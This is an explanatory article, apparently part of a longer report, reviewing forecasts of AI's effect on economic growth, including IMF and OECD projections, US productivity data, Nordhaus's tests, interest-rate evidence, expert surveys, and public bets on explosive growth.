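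*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) reviewed 14 forecasts of AI's economic effects and found that 13 don't discuss consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. One of them, by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, explicitly leaves out changes in quality and new products.

To judge whether life has improved, it would help to look at life expectancy, working hours and surveys of how much money people would accept to give up particular services. These surveys are unreliable for large changes, but they at least assign some value to free services.

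Physical measures avoid the deflator. Statisticians can count kilowatt-hours, tonnes of steel, new homes and robots without deciding how much better this year's AI is than last year's. They can also track computing capacity, although tripling it doesn't necessarily triple the benefit. Energy use would be a poor measure of a boom in AI cognitive work, because more efficient chips and software could deliver far more of it with the same electricity. But a boom in factories and robots could hardly happen without much more energy. If electricity use were doubling every three years while official figures showed GWP growing by 3% a year, the deflator would be the first thing to check.

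## What do the data and the forecasters say so far?

World economic growth has not sped up, even though AI has become far more capable. The typical forecaster expects American growth in 2030 to be only slightly faster than officially projected. Few people have estimated the chance of explosive growth, and their estimates range from about 10% to 65%.

### World growth in 2026 and 2027

In December, the OECD forecast world growth of 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua. In October, the IMF forecast 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027 (Kurtenbach, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). The world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, so growth has slowed a little during an AI investment boom.

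The slowdown is partly due to the war in Iran, which has pushed up oil prices. The IMF expects growth in emerging and developing economies to fall from 4.5% in 2025 to 3.7% in 2026, while growth in advanced economies rises slightly, from 2.0% to 2.1%, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). AI investment is offsetting some of the damage. But the war can't be hiding a large acceleration, because the forecast for 2027 is still below 2025's growth rate, even though it assumes that oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz resume by March.

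The IMF also estimates that world output in 2029 would be 0.6% higher than in its main forecast if AI investment paid off better and sooner than it expects, according to 中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. That would add about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth over three years. The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 points to annual productivity growth if people used it more widely and intensively. It found that fewer than 10% of people use AI every day and that most firms that have adopted AI have not yet reorganized their work around it.

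### The American investment boom

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of November 25, which Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). An annual rate is how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year, and it often varies a lot from quarter to quarter. The IMF expects growth of 2.3% for 2026 as a whole and for 2027.

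Productivity is a better guide to whether AI is changing how much people can produce. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years.

So far, AI has affected GDP mostly through the construction of data centers. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that this had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom on spending. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

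AI-related capital spending contributed a much higher 1.39 percentage points to American growth over the four quarters to September, according to a Business Today report that EconoTimes cites alongside *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). This figure probably counts imported chips and equipment in full. Most of the money goes on imports, which add to another country's GDP, so Furman's estimate is the better measure of the boom's effect on American output.

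Investment also adds to growth only while it keeps rising. If companies spent the same amount on data centers every year, the spending would count toward GDP each year but would not make it grow. Growth would then depend on what people did with the data centers. The IMF warns that investment could fall sharply if AI turns out less profitable than investors hope.

AI's abilities have changed far more than these figures. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on longer research tasks between March and October. Moll and Imas, who doubt that double-digit growth is near, agree that AI's capabilities are already exploding. They link to OpenAI's announcement of a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. Such a proof has almost no direct effect on GDP, and at present we can infer little about economic growth from AI's scores and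 discoveries.

### Nordhaus's tests

Growth figures alone could miss an acceleration that has only just begun. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity, which he defined as a sharp and continuing rise in growth caused by better computing. This requires computing to be a good substitute for other inputs, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) above 1. Falling computer prices would then make computing a larger part of the economy, which would be visible in ordinary statistics well before growth rose sharply.

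The table gives four of the signs, with Nordhaus's results and some newer evidence.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Newer American evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | No: 2.1% in the latest year |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | Yes: employees' share is heading for a record low |
| Computing and software make up more of the capital stock | Yes | Probably, given the spending on data centers |
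| Spending shifts towards products whose prices fall fastest | No | Mixed: down for computers since 2000, but up for AI |

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, because most of his tests failed and the trends that passed were so slow that it would still have been many decades away.

Capital's share of income has risen further since then. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). 2026 could be the first full year in which they make up less than half since records began in 1929. This measure leaves out what self-employed people earn, so it is lower than the usual estimates of labor's share. Capital's share was already rising when Nordhaus ran his tests, so AI can't be the only cause.

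The fourth sign may be starting to change. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American spending on AI computing more than doubled in 2025 even though AI became far cheaper. If buyers could not easily use AI in place of other things, we might expect them to spend less on it as it got cheaper. The rise fits a σ above 1, but it would also happen with a low σ if AI became able to do new kinds of work. And AI was still less than 1% of the economy in 2025, so spending on it could grow very fast for a few years and we still wouldn't know what will happen when it is ten or twenty times larger.

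### What interest rates should do

Investors who lend money for thirty years have a good reason to think about growth over that time. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this to work out what financial markets expect from AI. A standard equation connects the two:

$$r = \rho + \gamma g$$

Here $r$ is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, and $g$ is the expected growth of consumption per person. The parameter $\rho$ measures how impatient people are, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer.

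If you expected to be ten times as rich in twenty years, an extra $1,000 then would matter little to you, so you would save less now. When most people think this way, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract lenders. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found evidence for this in data from dozens of countries, where higher expected growth was associated with higher long-term real interest rates.

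Fear of a catastrophe would raise interest rates too, because people who don't expect to survive have little reason to save. High rates could therefore mean that investors expected either a boom or a disaster, but low rates are evidence that they expect neither.

With $\rho$ at 1% and $\gamma$ at 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%. In 2025, thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 2.5%, so investors as a group don't think explosive growth is coming soon. Long-term borrowing costs have been rising in the main advanced economies, according to China Securities Journal, but heavy public debt and borrowing for data centers could explain that without any change in expected growth.

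Investors could still think much faster growth has a reasonable chance. Suppose they were certain that consumption would grow by 2% a year for ten years and then by 30% a year for twenty. With the values above, a thirty-year bond that pays everything at the end would have to yield almost 22% a year. The table shows the yield if investors give this path only some probability and give the rest to steady 2% growth.

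| Chance of the boom | Real interest rate on the thirty-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

The rate rises so little at first because people buy the bond mainly in case there is no boom and they still need the money. The bond is worth as much to them as ever in that case, and a boom would make them rich anyway. Real interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth likely, but poor evidence about whether they give it a 5% or a 20% chance.

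Other factors also make it hard to infer growth expectations from interest rates. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which would lower rates. The gains might also go mainly to a few owners of AI companies, in which case most savers wouldn't expect to get much richer. And the yield on a thirty-year bond can't reflect expectations for the more than 40 years of the century after 2056.

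### What the forecasters expect

Most forecasts of AI's economic effects cover the United States over the next decade or so. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Daron Acemoglu, 2024) and *AI and Growth* (Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, 2024) estimate how much AI would add to productivity. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveys economists, AI experts and other groups. Korinek and colleagues at the Anthropic Institute developed three scenarios. EconoTimes reported a forecast by the economist Gad Levanon in November.

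Very few forecasts deal with explosive growth. They include Davidson's 2021 report, the review by Erdil and Besiroglu, and a 2023 debate in the magazine Asterisk between Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy.

| Economy | Forecast | Made in | Period | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Acemoglu | 2024 | Next 10 years | None | AI adds about 0.07 points a year to TFP growth |
| US | Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | Next 10 years | None | AI adds 0.5 to 1.3 points a year to TFP growth |
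| US | Karger and colleagues, median of each group | 2025–26 | 2030 | None | 2.5% growth |
| US | Karger and colleagues, experts | 2025–26 | To 2050 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | About 4% growth |
| US | Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | 2026 | 2030 | Limited use of AI | AI adds less than 0.5 points to growth |
| US | Korinek and colleagues, substantial scenario | 2026 | 2030 | Much wider use of AI | GDP rises by 8% |
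| US | Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 2026 | 2030 | AI does almost half of today's cognitive work | 15% growth |
| US | Levanon | 2026 | To 2031 | No recession | 3–4% growth |
| Advanced economies | Moll and Imas | 2026 | Next 10–15 years | None | 4–5% growth is a reasonable baseline, above 10% extremely unlikely |
| World | OECD | 2026 | 2027 | None | 3.3% growth |
| World | IMF | 2026 | 2027 | None | 3.4% growth |
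| World | Davidson | 2021 | To 2100 | None | More than a 10% chance of explosive growth |
| World | Erdil and Besiroglu | 2023 | To 2100 | AI that can broadly replace human labor | About a 50% chance of explosive growth |
| World | Besiroglu | 2023 | Long run | Advanced AI | 65% chance of explosive growth |
| World | Clancy | 2023 | Long run | Advanced AI | 10–20% chance of explosive growth |

Long-run forecasts that leave out advanced AI imply world growth of about 2.3% a year until 2100.

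### How to get from AI to 0.07 points

Acemoglu calculates AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of work that AI makes cheaper by the percentage saved. He estimated that AI could help with about 20% of the work in the economy, and that within ten years firms would find this worth paying for in about 23% of those cases, or 4.6% of all work. If AI cuts the cost of that work by about 14%, productivity rises by 0.046 × 0.14, or a little under 0.7% over the decade, which is about 0.07 percentage points a year.

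Aghion and Bunel used much the same method with more generous assumptions about adoption. The result is sensitive to such assumptions. Suppose AI can help with half of all work, firms use it for half of that, and it cuts costs there by 30%. Productivity then rises by 7.5%, or about 0.7 points a year. Aghion and Bunel expected the gains to be temporary unless AI also automated the search for new ideas.

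Both estimates rely on judgments about what AI could do in 2023 and 2024. Those judgments may be reasonable for chatbots that help people write, but they are a poor guide to agents that can do several hours of research unaided. The method also leaves out anything AI helps people invent, which matters little over two or three years but a great deal over several decades.

### The largest survey

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, summarizes a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and 401 members of the public. The full results split the AI experts into two groups, and the median forecast in each of the five groups was annual growth of about 2.5% in 2030. Government agencies and private forecasters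 typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

The researchers also asked how likely three levels of AI progress were by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI is better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, whether or not firms had adopted it. Economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%.

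Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year in 2050. American GDP would still be 25% larger in 2050 than with growth of 2.5%. The economists were much less certain about growth in 2050 under this scenario, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7%.

The low forecast is hard to reconcile with the scenario. Jones and Tonetti's model emphasizes weak links, yet it still projects growth of nearly 10% in 2040 if all machines improve as computers have. Machines that do most physical and mental work as cheaply as people by 2030 should have at least as large an effect by 2050. The economists attributed their forecasts to slow adoption, aging populations, political conflict, and shortages of chips and electricity. These are good reasons to expect little effect by 2030, but twenty more years is a long time to build power plants and reorganize firms.

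Some respondents may not have taken the scenario literally. In another result from the Forecasting Research Institute, roughly four in five people in every group thought little would have changed by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). The respondents may also have become more optimistic about AI since the survey ended in February, because it has improved quickly.

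### Scenarios are not predictions

For each of the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios, Korinek and colleagues assume a path for AI and calculate what it would do to output, wages and employment. They don't claim that any of the scenarios will happen. The extreme scenario shows that growth of 15% in 2030 is possible in their model if AI takes over cognitive work very quickly, but it doesn't show that such growth is likely. In that scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

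They also asked American adults what they expected from AI. Views varied widely, but the median answers fit the substantial scenario, in which GDP rises by 8% and cognitive employment falls by 4% by 2030. If the 8% comes on top of ordinary growth over four years, it adds about 2 points a year. The median member of the public in Karger and colleagues' survey expected total growth of only 2.5% a year. People unused to thinking about growth rates may answer quite differently depending on how the question is asked, so neither survey is strong evidence about what the public believes.

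The forecasts of explosive growth can't be compared directly. Erdil and Besiroglu's 50% applies only if people develop AI that can broadly replace human labor, while Davidson's figure already includes the possibility that such AI never arrives. All of these numbers are personal judgments made several years ago, so they show how much informed people can disagree but don't give a reliable probability.

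### Bets on explosive growth

In August 2026, Benjamin Moll bet the philosopher William MacAskill that American output per person would not grow by 15% in a single year before the end of 2033. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll pays $40,000 to a charity of MacAskill's choice if output per person grows that fast, and MacAskill pays Moll $10,000 if it doesn't. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen made the same bet against Andrew Ho, each risking $25,000 against $100,000.

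The bet uses official real GDP per person, and counts only humans as people even if statisticians someday include AI systems in the population. MacAskill wins if output per person in any quarter is at least 15% above its highest level from a year or more before. A rebound from a recession wouldn't count. If output per person fell by 10% and then rose by 20%, it would be only 8% above its old peak.

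At these odds, both sides break even if the chance of such growth is 20%, so Moll presumably thinks it is lower and MacAskill higher. We can't infer exactly what either believes from the odds. Money would be worth less to most people after a boom this large, so anyone betting on one has a reason to want better odds. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, sides with Moll.

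EconoTimes later described larger stakes, with Moll risking $80,000 to win $20,000. It also listed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson on Moll's, though neither appears in the August terms. Hanson expects the economy to enter a much faster growth mode someday, so he can doubt that it will happen by 2033 without contradicting his theory.

The threshold is close to the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, in which total GDP grows by 15% in 2030. Growth per person would be slightly lower if the population is still growing. MacAskill therefore needs AI to affect the economy at least as fast as in that scenario, but this can happen up to three years later.

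Other bets cover the whole world and allow more time. Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to speed up growth enormously, bet Ted Sanders that world output would exceed its previous yearly peak by 30% in some year before 2043. Barnett also wins if world energy use exceeds its own previous peak by that much, according to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*. Including energy makes the bet depend less on how output is adjusted for inflation. The economist Bryan Caplan, who writes Bet On It, also offered to bet against Barnett, although he expected to lose an earlier bet with Barnett about AI.

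*My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes another of Caplan's bets. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if real world output in any year by the end of 2044 is plausibly at least four times an earlier level, or if another of the agreed conditions holds. Karnofsky thinks AI will change the world economy dramatically but is unsure whether for better or worse. The bet depends on true real output rather than the official figure, so growth that official statistics miss still counts, but Caplan has to judge the result.

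### Why the forecasts differ so much

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the forecasts cover different periods. Moll and Imas limit their claim to the next 10 to 15 years, while Davidson's figure runs to 2100, so someone could agree with all three. For example, a forecast of 4% growth in 2040 is compatible with a forecast of 30% growth in 2080.

The forecasts also make very different assumptions about AI. In the Anthropic Institute model, changing how quickly AI improves and spreads is enough to raise its effect on growth from less than half a percentage point to well over 10. Cunningham, who collected forecasts of AI's economic effects, thought the main disagreement was about how fast AI's abilities would improve.

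Karger and colleagues found the opposite among the experts they surveyed, who disagreed more about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario than about how likely each scenario was. Each expert gave a probability and a growth forecast for each scenario, so the researchers could separate the two kinds of disagreement. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 3.5% with rapid AI progress and 2.4% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%. Their overall forecasts differ by about 0.2 percentage points. If instead both give rapid progress a 14% chance, but one expects growth of 1% in that case and the other 7%, their forecasts differ by more than 0.8 points.

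Most respondents thought that even rapid AI progress would raise growth by only a percentage point or two, so disagreeing about how likely such progress was couldn't change their forecasts much. If they had expected 15% growth in the rapid scenario, its probability would have mattered a great deal, so this result doesn't mean that AI's abilities matter little for growth.

Experts disagree about the effects of the same AI partly because they make different assumptions about σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if cognitive work became infinitely productive. Spread over 15 years, that gain would add about 1.2% a year to output if σ is 0.3 and 8.5% if it is 0.75. Few forecasters give a value for σ, but anyone who expects physical work and care to hold the economy back is in effect assuming a low one.

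Several economists in the survey also doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. By contrast, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested that AI could bring growth of 10 to 15% a year, and his colleague Sholto Douglas advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, according to Moll and Imas. But such predictions may not be typical even of the AI industry, since the median employee of an AI company in Karger and colleagues' survey expected growth of about 2.5% in 2030, in line with other respondents.

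Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may differ less in their beliefs about AI than in the beliefs they started with. Suppose one person initially gives explosive growth a 1% chance and another gives it 30%. Both see evidence that is three times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. The first should now give it about 3% and the second about 56%, so the gap between them in percentage points has grown, though neither has made a mistake. Ordinary growth in 2026 does little to narrow the gap, because someone who expects the acceleration in the 2040s would have predicted that too.
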